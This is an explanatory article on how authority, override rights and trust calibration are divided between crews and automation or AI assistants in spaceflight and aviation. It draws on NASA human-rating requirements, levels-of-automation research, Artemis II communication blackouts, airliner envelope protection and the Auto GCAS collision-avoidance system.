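# Human authority and trust calibration for AI assistants in crewed spacecraft and other high-stakes operations

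## Authority, override and trust: the terms and the setting

People and machines run crewed spacecraft, airliners and many hospital wards together. For a long time the machines mostly held a course, kept a pressure steady or sounded an alarm. They now also diagnose faults, recommend responses and, in some designs, act before anyone has agreed. An AI assistant in this setting is software that diagnoses, recommends, answers questions or acts for a crew, whether it runs on fixed rules, machine learning or a language model.

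When a crew and a machine share work, authority determines which decisions the machine may make, whether the crew can reverse them, and whether the machine may ever reverse the crew's decisions. Engineers and regulators settle most of this in written requirements before flight. The crew must also decide, on the spot, how far to trust the information and advice the machine gives them. Engineers tend to work on authority and psychologists on trust, but the two are hard to separate, because the right to override a computer is of little use to a crew that cannot tell when the computer is wrong.

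### Authority, ability and responsibility

Authority is the power to decide or carry out an action. It is easily confused with the ability to act and with responsibility for the outcome. An episode from Artemis II, the NASA mission that flew four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, helps show the difference. In *'Cabin leak suspected'*, Dobrijevic (2026) reports that Victor Glover, the mission's pilot, recalled a warning of a suspected cabin leak about 15 minutes before the engine burn that was to send the Orion capsule to the Moon. The crew and mission control weighed the warning, which proved false. Glover thought the same warning five minutes later could have changed everything, presumably because they would have had so little time to work out what it meant.

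Orion's monitoring equipment could detect signs of a leak, though imperfectly. The people on board and in Houston had the authority to go ahead with the burn or call it off. If the designers had wired the leak warning to the engine controller so that a suspected leak cancelled the burn, the sensors would have been just as good at detecting leaks, but the authority would have moved to the software. A false alarm could then have kept the crew from going to the Moon.

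Responsibility would have stayed with people in either design. In TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*, Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, says that in aviation, space and medicine, humans have the final say and "AI cannot be held responsible for safety". People can remain responsible even when they don't have the final say. If a launch-abort system fires by itself, the crew has no say at that moment, but the system's designers and operators are still responsible for what it does.

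People can also have more responsibility than they are able to carry out. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation had created more and more jobs over the previous 15 years that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. Someone in such a job formally has full authority, but when the machine fails, they have to use that authority over a system they have hardly touched all day.

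### Automated, autonomous, manual

NASA's vocabulary comes from human-rating, its process for certifying that a space system is safe enough to carry people. NASA (2023) sets out the technical requirements in a standard whose definitions come from an older agency directive. Two of these definitions differ from everyday usage, and much of the public discussion of "autonomous" spacecraft blurs them.

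"Automated" means that a machine controls a system or operation in place of a human. "Autonomous" means that a space system can operate without any system on Earth, including communication with mission control or real-time support from it. A spacecraft that its crew steers by hand on the far side of the Moon is autonomous but not automated. A capsule whose computer follows commands from Houston is automated but not autonomous while it needs those commands. NASA requires autonomous operation of every function whose loss would be catastrophic, so that the crew's survival does not depend on a radio link. Whether a person or a computer performs those functions is a separate decision.

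The same standard defines manual control as the crew's ability to bypass automation and control a system directly. For a flight path, this means the crew can fly any path the flight control system can physically produce, not just choose from options the guidance computer offers. The standard defines "override" only as taking precedence over system control functions, without specifying who or what takes precedence. It is more useful to define an override narrowly, as a human action that stops, replaces or prevents an automated one. NASA gives crews that power, with an important exception discussed under the case for crew authority.

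### Stages and levels

"How automated is it?" has no single answer for most real systems, because a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work into four stages, each of which can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. With a cabin leak as the example, they are:

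- gathering information (sensors sample the cabin pressure);
- analysing it (software compares the readings with what it should expect and flags a possible leak);
- choosing what to do (continue, close a valve, cancel the burn);
- acting (the valve closes, or the engine stays off).

A spacecraft might automate the first two almost completely and leave the last two to the crew. The Artemis II warning roughly followed this division.

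The usual reference for how far to automate is a ten-point scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles and cautiously advised adding modest computer aids while keeping people in charge of higher-level planning and decisions. The scale has long been used outside that setting. A later version, used by Parasuraman and colleagues, runs approximately as follows.

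| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
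| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without asking or reporting |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for authority, because if the crew doesn't respond, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. At level 6, a crew member who is asleep, overloaded or looking at another display has therefore in effect consented. From level 7 upwards, an override can only halt or undo an action already under way, which doesn't help if the action is irreversible.

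NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars gives two examples at different levels of the scale. In December 2025 it made drives that generative AI had planned; TechTarget reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude models to propose the waypoints. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* reports that engineers checked the plan in a digital twin, a software copy of the rover and its surroundings, before sending it to Mars. This arrangement is around level 4 or 5. The same analysis describes AEGIS, software that in 2022 picked rock targets for one of the rover's instruments without waiting for Earth, under scientific objectives that the mission team had set. For that one narrow choice, AEGIS was at level 7 or above. AEGIS had more authority although it was the older and simpler program, and in general you can infer little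 about a system's level from its sophistication.

The level of automation is a design decision. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge it mainly by its effects on the operator's mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next), complacency and loss of skill. Their secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a paper in *Ergonomics* (1999), notes that designers had traditionally given each task either to the human or to the machine, and that researchers had begun to discuss intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved.

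The scheme's single line from "human does everything" to "computer does everything" implies that more automation must mean less human control. This is doubtful, because a throttle that coordinates a dozen valves automates a great deal and gives the pilot more control over thrust. Replying to a critique by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning also agree that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what people see in practice. The stages and levels are therefore much more useful for describing what a machine may do than for predicting how the crew will respond.

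### Trust, reliance and calibration

Human-factors researchers define trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, whether they accept, check or ignore it. John Lee and Katrina See set out the distinction in *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that later work draws on heavily.

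A crew's trust in a system often matches their behaviour, but not always. A crew that doubts a navigation computer may still follow it because they have no time to check it and nothing better to follow. Another crew may trust the computer completely but still check it because the procedure requires them to. An observer can therefore misjudge what crews believe from what they do, and a questionnaire about trust can be a poor predictor of what they will do in an emergency.

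Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do in the current situation. A leak detector, for example, might work very well in steady flight but poorly while cabin pressure is changing. A crew with a single overall opinion of it would trust it too little in steady flight and too much during the pressure change, even if that opinion were accurate on average. Good calibration can also mean low trust, as when a crew has little trust in a system that performs poorly.

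When calibration fails, people usually either rely on automation where they shouldn't, or neglect or switch off automation that would have helped. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the first error misuse and the second disuse in *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997). Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley's term abuse refers to designers and managers automating a function without regard for the people who must work with it. Automation bias, which is closely related to misuse, is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, instead of checking other evidence.

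In the cabin-leak case, calling off the burn because of the warning alone would have been misuse, and dismissing the warning because such warnings are usually false would have been disuse. A crew that dismissed it would have been right that day, but we cannot tell from one good outcome whether a crew used sound judgement or habitually ignores alarms. Measuring calibration requires cases in which the system is right as well as cases in which it is wrong.

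The machine's designers bear part of the burden. NASA's human-rating requirements already cover software that only gives advice. The agency's overview of its human-system standard lists "Decision Aid Clarity" and "Decision Aid Limitation Notification" in the same group as the requirement for override and shut-down capabilities.

### Out of contact with Earth

On most spaceflights, an astronaut who doubts an alarm has a great advantage over an airline pilot, because many specialists on the ground can see the same data as long as the radio link works.

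On April 6, 2026, Artemis II lost contact with Earth on schedule. NASA's plan for the day, *Artemis II Flight Day 6* (2026), predicted a blackout of about 40 minutes, from 6:44 to 7:25 p.m. Eastern time, while the Moon blocked signals between Orion and the Deep Space Network's antennas. The live updates in *Artemis II Flight Day 6* show that during the blackout Orion made its closest approach to the Moon, about 4,067 miles above the surface, and reached its greatest distance from Earth, 252,756 miles. The blackout stopped telemetry as well as voice, according to Hindustan Times' *Why was there a 40-minute blackout in NASA's Artemis II mission?*, so controllers could neither advise the crew nor see what the spacecraft was doing.

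In Live Science's *'We're never going to come home'*, Reid Wiseman, the commander, recalls that at about this point he watched the distance counter climb past the maximum Houston had given him and feared that something had gone terribly wrong. This was a small calibration problem, because the instrument reading conflicted with the forecast from the ground. NASA's times put the maximum distance inside the blackout. If those times are right, he could not have asked Houston which to believe. However, Live Science also describes a crewmate reporting to mission control at that moment, which does not quite fit NASA's times.

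Artemis II flew on established flight-control systems, as Eurasia Review points out, and no AI made decisions in this episode. The generative AI that Murphy describes in the Artemis programme does jobs on the ground, such as searching through technical documents, requirements and telemetry. The mission is relevant because it shows the conditions under which a crew and any onboard software must manage alone.

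A second blackout came four days later, when plasma around the capsule interrupted communications during re-entry. Eurasia Review notes that a rover that loses contact can stop and wait, but a capsule descending through the atmosphere cannot. Doing nothing until Earth answers is therefore a safe rule for a rover but a fatal one for a capsule during re-entry.

Eurasia Review puts the signal delay between Earth and Mars at roughly four to 24 minutes each way, depending on where the planets are, and TechTarget gives the same upper figure. A question and its answer can therefore take 48 minutes. Relay satellites could shorten or remove the communication gap behind the Moon, but they cannot eliminate the Mars delay because signals cannot travel faster than light.

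If a warning like Glover's came 15 minutes before a burn on a ship near Mars, at the longest delay, the crew's report would still be on its way to Earth when the engine lit. The reply would reach them 33 minutes after ignition. Mission control could still help with slow problems, such as a failing pump or a plan for next week. For anything with a deadline shorter than the round trip, the decision would fall to the crew, the onboard software, or rules written before launch. TechTarget reports that a NASA laboratory has put the ground-support risk for human Mars missions in the agency's most serious category.

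### Three views of who should decide

With the ground out of reach, or merely too slow, authority has to rest somewhere on the vehicle. There are three main views of where:

- The crew should have the final say over automation, because people can recognise situations that the designers did not foresee and because people answer for the result.
- Automation should be able to overrule the crew, or act without asking them, where the danger develops faster than a person can respond or where people predictably make the fatal mistake.
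- Designers should divide authority by task and situation, and should fix before the flight which decisions belong to the crew, which belong to the machine, and when control passes between them.

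## The case for giving the crew final authority

The argument for crew authority begins with the premise that a crew will eventually face a failure the engineers didn't foresee. NASA takes roughly this view in its human-rating standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. The agency acknowledges that it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour, and holds that the crew improves the system's performance in many scenarios.

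Spare computers don't protect a crew from a software bug that all the computers share. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), a NASA document for missions beyond low Earth orbit, describes what happens when several computers running the same program meet the same unexpected condition at once. Comparing their outputs no longer isolates the fault. In the worst case, the only remedy is to restart them, which can take longer than the crew has. A crew that can fly the vehicle is a backup that doesn't share the bug.

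Supporters of crew authority also point out that the crew will die if the decision is wrong. This is a good reason to expect the crew to try hard, and many people would say it gives them a claim to decide. It is weaker as an engineering argument, because having their lives at stake does not make the crew better at diagnosing an engine fault in three seconds.

People who hold this view generally accept that software will fly most of the mission, but they want the crew to be able to take control back.

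### What the NASA standard gives the crew

NASA took the requirements in its 2023 standard from an earlier directive, *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), without changing their substance. Much of the wording on crew control dates from a 2008 revision. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, an agency presentation on their history, counts about 59 technical requirements in 2003 and about 32 in 2008, as NASA moved from prescribing designs to asking for analysis. The agency has deferred many of its own experts' comments to a future revision, and its *8000* series list of safety standards still shows only the first version. None of the requirements deals specifically with machine learning.

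Clause 4.4.1 sets the general rule. The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft and its subsystems wherever this:

- is necessary for the mission;
- would prevent a catastrophic event, meaning one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or destroys a major part of the vehicle in a way that could;
- would prevent an abort, the forced early return of the crew to Earth.

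Any one of these is enough. Monitoring here means being able to tell where the vehicle is, what condition it is in and what it is doing. Bayt adds that the purpose of monitoring is to let the crew judge whether the system is performing adequately or they need to step in.

The clause gives the crew control only where crew control helps. Under NASA's rationale, designers should consider whether a person could perform the function at all and could react in time. Because this argument rests on results, the crew's share of control could shrink if automation became clearly better at preventing catastrophes.

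### Overriding an automated abort

Clause 4.4.2 comes closest to a right of override. The crew must be able to manually override higher-level software, including automated aborts and changes of configuration or mode, when "the transition to manual control of the system will not cause a catastrophic event". Higher-level software manages the vehicle as a whole, unlike the loop that meters propellant through one valve.

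During design, the program and NASA's Technical Authorities, who oversee safety independently of the program's managers, decide how to implement the clause and record the decision in the certification plan. If the designers conclude that a handover would be unsafe and leave out the switch, an astronaut who judges it safe during the flight has no way to carry it out.

Suppose a spacecraft is on its way to the Moon when its software detects falling pressure in a propellant tank. The software announces that in ten minutes it will abort the mission and fire the engine to return home. The crew check a second sensor and conclude that the first has failed. If they stop the abort, the spacecraft keeps coasting on its existing path. The handover is not dangerous, so 4.4.2 requires the designers to make it possible. This holds even if the crew are wrong about the sensor, because the requirement depends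 on whether the handover itself would be catastrophic. If they change their minds, they may still have time to start the abort themselves.

The same crew might instead be on a rocket climbing through the atmosphere when the monitoring system detects that an engine is about to break apart and the booster will explode in about three seconds. NASA requires the system to start the abort automatically in this case (4.7.1.3), because the failure would take effect too quickly for anything else. Waiting for the crew's consent, or giving them two seconds to veto, would use up the time the capsule needs to get clear, and once the escape motor has fired, there is little left to override. The program could reasonably conclude that a veto in this situation fails the condition in 4.4.2.

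A crew might also switch off the automatic abort in advance, for example if they learn early in the climb that a sensor feeding it is faulty. The clause seems to cover this, although its wording fits badly because switching off the abort doesn't give the crew manual control. The rocket continues to fly under its own guidance. The sensible reading is that the override must not itself cause a catastrophe.

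NASA gives people much more freedom to start an abort than to stop one. It requires that both the crew and ground control be able to start an ascent abort, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system. The difference makes sense because a needless abort loses a rocket and a mission, while failing to abort when necessary probably kills the crew. In its rationale, NASA counts three crewed launch vehicles that failed catastrophically on the pad or during ascent, a Space Shuttle and two Soyuz, and credits the abort system with saving both Soyuz crews.

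(Anyone looking up 4.4.2 will find that it refers back to 4.3.1, which concerns failure tolerance. This looks like a slip from renumbering. In Bayt's version the same sentence points to the rule on monitoring and control.)

### Why picking from a menu is not manual control

Clause 4.5.1 requires that the crew be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points) by hand. NASA's rationale explicitly rules out meeting this requirement by having the guidance computer offer four landing sites and letting the crew pick one.

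Navigation software estimates where a spacecraft is and how fast it is moving. Guidance software plans a path from there to the target, and the flight control system fires thrusters or moves engines to follow it. If the crew can only choose from a menu of four destinations and the navigation estimate is two kilometres off, guidance will calculate all four paths from the wrong starting point, and no choice on the menu will correct the error. A menu is also limited to options its programmers anticipated, and the case for crew control rests on situations they did not foresee.

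At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass guidance and command the flight control system directly. With only this minimum, a serious fault in the flight control software can disable the crew's hand controller along with the autopilot. NASA describes a separate flight control system, which also bypasses failures in the main one, as the most robust solution.

For vehicles other than the crew's own, NASA accepts a much more limited set of commands. When an uncrewed spacecraft approaches a crewed one, the crew must at least be able to command it to hold, continue or break away (4.6.1). These commands are probably enough, because the crew mostly need to prevent a collision.

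The requirement for manual control has one formal exception, the atmospheric part of the climb from Earth, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 km). A rocket has to follow a narrow path there to stay within its structural and thermal limits. The crew typically know that path only from the guidance computer, so a pilot could only copy what the computer was about to do. The exception applies only if analysis has shown that these limits remove the benefit of manual control. The notes to the requirement also exempt phases in which nobody has active control, such as a descent under parachutes.

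Engineers have long argued over manual control during ascent. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a 1998 document called for manual control in all phases of flight. In 2003 NASA limited it during ascent to cases where the vehicle's margins allowed it, and the present wording followed in 2008. Crews could steer the Saturn rockets and the Space Shuttle during ascent, but none ever did so in flight, and Shuttle flight rules prohibited it for the first 90 seconds. Sceptics can argue from this record that the capability was unnecessary, while supporters can argue that it was a worthwhile safeguard even though no crew needed it. About 150 crewed launches are too few to settle the matter, because failures that would call for manual steering are rare.

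Bayt's version for deep-space systems leaves the exception out of the requirement and keeps the reasoning in a note, presumably because the rockets that launch crews from Earth fall under the older directive. It keeps the rule against menus word for word, and that rule is relevant to the dispute over manual control of SpaceX's Starship lunar lander.

### Whether the vehicle is fit to fly by hand

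A hand controller is of little use if the spacecraft wallows or overshoots in response to it. Clause 4.5.2 therefore requires "Level 1" handling qualities, the accepted standard for military aircraft in most situations. The measure comes from *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* (Cooper and Harper, 1969).

A test pilot flies a defined task, such as holding position near a docking port, with one tolerance for desired performance and a looser one for adequate performance. The pilot then judges, in turn, whether the vehicle is controllable, whether adequate performance is achievable with a tolerable workload, and whether the vehicle is satisfactory without improvement. These answers lead to a band of ratings, and the pilot picks a number within it.

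| Rating | What the pilot found |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Satisfactory as it is; desired performance takes little or no extra effort |
| 4–6 | At least adequate performance with a tolerable workload, but the faults warrant improvement |
| 7–9 | Adequate performance out of reach with a tolerable workload, or control itself in doubt |
| 10 | The pilot will lose control during some part of the task |

Level 1 corresponds to ratings of 1 to 3. The scale measures effort as well as precision, so two spacecraft could dock equally accurately and still receive a 2 and a 5 because one made the pilot work much harder. This matters in an emergency because a pilot who is already working at full capacity has no attention left for a second problem. Each rating applies to a particular vehicle and task, so a good score for docking is little evidence of how the vehicle handles in landing. The ratings also only rank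 handling from better to worse, and an average of 4 might hide one pilot who was comfortable and another who was struggling.

Orion is an example of the requirement in practice. *Orion Handling Qualities During ISS Proximity Operations and Docking*, a study from the earlier Constellation programme, explains that Orion could dock by itself, but planners expected crews to fly the first dockings with the International Space Station manually. Automation handles most of Orion's piloting, but NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* (2026) describes the Artemis II crew manoeuvring the spacecraft by hand near its spent upper stage for about 70 minutes. Before the flight, Glover said the aim was to check that the handling suited more complex missions, such as docking with a lunar lander, according to Aerospace America.

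However, the clause requires Level 1 only when no failure has degraded flight control. Under NASA's rationale, Level 2 (in practice, ratings of 4 to 6) may be acceptable after such failures, but the requirement sets no minimum for those cases. The crew should have a vehicle that flies well if guidance fails and the thrusters still work normally. But if the flight control system itself is damaged, they may need manual control most and have the least assurance about how the vehicle will handle.

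### Slips, software faults and lost contact

People with authority can also make mistakes. Clause 4.3.3 requires the system to tolerate at least one inadvertent action by an operator, a term that includes people in mission control, without a catastrophe. Clause 4.3.4 extends this to cases where part of the system has already failed. The designers must verify the protection with a human error analysis, which may require the system to tolerate two or more such actions.

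These clauses cover slips, such as a sleeve catching a switch, but don't protect the crew from a deliberate decision that turns out to be wrong. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* recounts that the 2003 version went further and required systems to tolerate two human errors of any kind, including failures to act. The astronauts' own office objected that some of this protection had been overbearing on the space station and had done little for safety. Guarding against every kind of error also made systems more complicated, which created new errors. NASA narrowed the rule to two inadvertent actions in 2005, and to a minimum of one in 2008.

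Asking for confirmation is a common safeguard. NASA's human-system standard requires it before any critical, hazardous, irreversible or destructive command. Confirming takes a moment and some attention, which could matter a good deal when starting an abort but hardly matters when purging a tank.

Clause 4.3.5 deals with the opposite danger, hazardous behaviour by critical software. NASA requires some means of mitigating any such behaviour, including erroneous outputs, that would lead to a catastrophe. It does not specify the method, because the right one depends on the phase of flight and how quickly the hazard takes effect. The method could be a crew override or independent backup software. The Space Shuttle had a fifth computer with separately written code, which the crew could switch to.

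The Constellation programme studied whether its vehicles also needed a backup for their main software. The Ares rocket team decided against one because the flight was short and the code relatively simple. The Orion team decided to include one for dynamic phases, such as ascent and re-entry, when nobody could restore the main software in time. It also planned a manual survival mode in which the crew could breathe, communicate and control critical power without any computer, and could control the capsule's roll by hand in an emergency entry.

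In some phases no such fallback is practical. Bayt lists three ways to deal with a fault that hits every copy of a program: build a system that works despite it, recover the software before the hazard takes effect, or accept the risk with a written justification. The third is for cases where full failure tolerance would be unreasonable, or where there is too little time to prevent the catastrophe, which the document calls "blackout zones". An override switch wouldn't necessarily help in a blackout zone either.

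The rule that vital functions must work without Earth (4.3.9) takes authority from Houston and, on one NASA reading, gives some of it to software rather than to the crew. *HR-39*, a handbook page for NASA's software engineers, notes that the crew might be absent or incapacitated, and so says the vehicle should be able to put itself into a safe state without help from the crew or the ground. If a cabin has lost pressure, for example, there may be nobody inside who can approve anything.

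### Pilots, autopilots and Boeing's soft limits

Aviation law states final authority much more plainly than NASA's standard does. Under the US Federal Aviation Regulations (section 91.3), the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has the final authority over its operation. In an emergency that demands immediate action, the pilot may break the operating rules as far as the emergency requires. This settles disputes between people, such as a captain and an air traffic controller, but it doesn't oblige the aircraft's software to obey the captain. Any such requirement would be in the rules on how manufacturers build aircraft.

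The US certification rule for autopilots on large aircraft (section 25.1329) requires a quick-disconnect control within each pilot's reach. It also requires that the autopilot create no hazard when a pilot pushes against it without disconnecting it. An accident at Nagoya in 1994 shows why the second requirement is needed. The crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then pushed forward on the controls to continue the approach. The autopilot countered by trimming the tail towards nose-up. The pilots could overpower it for a while, but doing so without disconnecting it left the aircraft badly out of trim. The aircraft climbed steeply and stalled, and 264 people died.

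Boeing took the principle further in the 777, its first airliner with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The 777's envelope protection software resists commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits, but does not block them. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can keep pushing and bank further. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to within 30 degrees. The controls also become heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall or exceeds its speed limit. Airbus, by contrast, generally uses limits that a pilot cannot override in normal operation.

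Boeing's arrangement is a good compromise. The extra force alerts a confused pilot that something is wrong and makes it unlikely that a pilot will exceed the limit by accident. A pilot can still exceed it for a good reason, such as avoiding a collision. But the software cannot distinguish good reasons from bad ones, so a disoriented pilot who pushes hard enough will also exceed the limit.

Charles Billings, a physician and researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, gave the general theory in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996). He started from the premise that the pilot bears the responsibility for the safety of the flight, and concluded that pilots must remain in command. The rest of his principles concern what command takes in practice:

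- pilots must be actively involved, and adequately informed;
- they must be able to monitor the automation, which must therefore be predictable;
- the automation must also monitor the pilots;
- each party must know what the other intends to do.

Under Billings's "human-centred" principles, a pilot who can switch off the autopilot but doesn't know what it is about to do isn't in command. Billings also wanted machines to watch for human error, but he didn't conclude that they should correct it against the pilot's will.

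### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put a similar idea into general law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

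Unlike NASA's override clause, Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but it is vaguer about physical control. A stop button suits software that ranks patients in an emergency department, because the staff can go back to ranking them themselves, but it is much less suitable for a capsule during re-entry, when there may be no safe way to halt.

The article doesn't bind anyone yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

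Its reach in aviation will be limited even then. The Act leaves civil aircraft to the EU's aviation safety regulation, and requires the European Commission only to take Article 14 and the related requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components. Article 14 therefore gives an airline captain no direct power to override anything.

### What an override is worth without information, time and skill

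One objection to all these rules is that a right to override is close to worthless on its own. The crew also needs to know that something is wrong, have enough time to act, and be able to do the job better than the machine they switch off. If any of these is missing, the override mainly shifts blame to the crew, because the designer can say they should have used it.

NASA partly answers this in a note to the clause on manual control. It states that manual control cannot be safe or accurate without "situational awareness tools" that show the vehicle's status, give feedback and indicate where to steer. Examples include telemetry, displays, video, instruments and windows. Designers must verify in a cockpit environment that the tools are adequate, not just list them in a specification. A hand controller in a cabin with no view and one frozen display would not meet this requirement.

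This covers information fairly well, at least for steering. The standard also requires the vehicle to detect and announce faults in critical systems, and Bayt's version adds that the announcement must reach crew members anywhere in the cabin, soon enough for the hazard in question. The standard covers skill less fully. Good handling qualities reduce the skill a pilot needs, but the requirement for them is a design standard and doesn't set how often a crew must practise.

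Giving the crew enough time to take over is the hardest part, because better displays can't add time. The standard mostly handles this with exceptions that let the machine act when a handover would be catastrophic or a failure develops too fast for the crew to respond. This is reasonable, but it depends on designers knowing how long a crew needs to take over, which has to be found by experiment.

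The note on tools also belongs to the clause on flying, and the clause on overriding software has no equivalent. A pilot who doubts the guidance computer during a docking can look out of the window, but a crew member who doubts an AI assistant's diagnosis of a failing pump has nothing to check it against unless the designers provide the raw pressure and temperature readings in a form a person can use. If NASA tested diagnosis the way it tests steering, designers would have to put a crew in a simulator with a wrong diagnosis on the screen and see whether the crew could use those readings to spot the error.

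## The case for letting automation overrule the crew

Some failures kill people faster than anyone can notice a warning, decide what to do and act. Supporters of automated authority argue that making the machine wait for a person in those cases leads to deaths without preserving human judgement, because the person has no time to exercise any. They extend the argument to people who have enough time but predictably can't use it, such as a pilot who has passed out.

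NASA accepts part of this argument in the exceptions to its override clause. Supporters would go further and give the machine authority wherever the timing is similar, in any vehicle or plant.

### The time budget

The argument depends on a comparison of times. Let T be the time from the first detectable sign of a failure to the moment of harm. Let d be the time the sensors and software need to detect and confirm the failure, h the time a person needs to notice, decide and act, and e the time the remedy takes to work. A machine acting alone succeeds if

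d + e ≤ T

and a machine that must wait for a person succeeds only if

d + h + e ≤ T.

A requirement for human consent is therefore fatal whenever d + e ≤ T < d + h + e.

Suppose the rocket's booster will explode in about three seconds. For illustration, assume the software needs 0.2 seconds to confirm the failure and the escape motor needs 1.5 seconds to carry the capsule far enough away. An automatic abort then takes 1.7 seconds, leaving 1.3 seconds to spare. If an alert astronaut needs two more seconds to notice the warning, decide and turn the abort handle, the total rises to 3.7 seconds and the crew die.

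The astronaut would not have time to veto this abort. If the software announces the abort and waits for an objection, it can wait at most 1.3 seconds or the capsule will leave too late, but the astronaut needs two seconds to object. If the failure took 30 seconds to develop, any wait between 2 and 28.3 seconds would work, so timing would be no reason to deny the crew a veto. A descent to the Moon, which SpaceX plans to automate, lasts minutes and could include both fast and slow failures.

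h varies widely, because a pilot who expects a failure responds much faster than one who doesn't. Designers need to know how long slow responses take, because if they design for the average, about half the crews will respond too late.

Two Soyuz launches show the difference between a human and an automatic abort. In 1983 a fire on the launch pad burned through control cables, so launch controllers had to send the abort command by radio. The escape motor fired only seconds before the rocket exploded, but the crew survived. In 2018 a side booster struck the core of the rocket about two minutes into the flight. The abort system acted by itself, and that crew also survived.

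### Airbus's hard limits

On a fly-by-wire Airbus, "normal law" is the set of rules the flight computers use to interpret the pilot's sidestick when the computers and sensors are working properly. These rules include limits that the pilot cannot override. On the A330, the limits are roughly 67 degrees of bank, 30 degrees nose-up, 15 degrees nose-down and, with the flaps retracted, 2.5 times the force of gravity in a pull-up.

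The protection against stalling matters most here. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the oncoming air) becomes too large. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) described the A330's protection in detail when it investigated an accident that the system caused. Drawing on ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) and the general design of Airbus controls, the sequence is as follows:

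1. Sensors on both sides of the fuselage measure the angle of attack, and three primary computers check the readings against each other.
2. As the angle approaches the stall, the meaning of the sidestick changes. Pulling back now selects an angle of attack, and pulling fully back selects the highest angle the software allows.
3. If the computed angle still exceeds the limit, the computer in charge orders the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail, to push the nose down. It does this whatever the pilot is doing with the stick.
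4. Normal control returns when the angle falls below the limit.

Airbus argues that a hard limit lets the pilot act faster. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back at once and get close to the wing's best climb. With a soft limit, the pilot has to feel for the edge of the stall while frightened and short of time. But a hard limit also prevents a pull-up that would overstress the aircraft, even if the alternative is hitting the mountain.

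Pilots can remove the limits only indirectly, by switching off computers or sensor units until the aircraft reverts to a simpler control law. The limits also disappear when the computers lose reliable data, so a crew can lose the protection just when flying becomes harder. This happened on Air France 447 in 2009, before the crew stalled the aircraft.

### Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness, become disoriented or fixate on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which Lockheed Martin developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, takes control of the aircraft to prevent them.

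Auto GCAS continuously combines the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. When a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the F-35 version first prompts the pilot, takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond, and returns control once the aircraft is out of danger.

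The developers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, the second that it not impede the pilot, and the third that it avoid the collision. This ranking explains why the system acts at the last moment. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive at the ground, so a system that took control during normal manoeuvres would be a nuisance and perhaps dangerous. Pilots would switch it off and lose its protection.

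The pilot can override Auto GCAS. This barely reduces safety, because an unconscious pilot won't use the override and a conscious one who does probably has a reason. In one case Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. The system took control and began the recovery while he was unconscious, and when he woke partway through, he was able to add to it by pulling harder.

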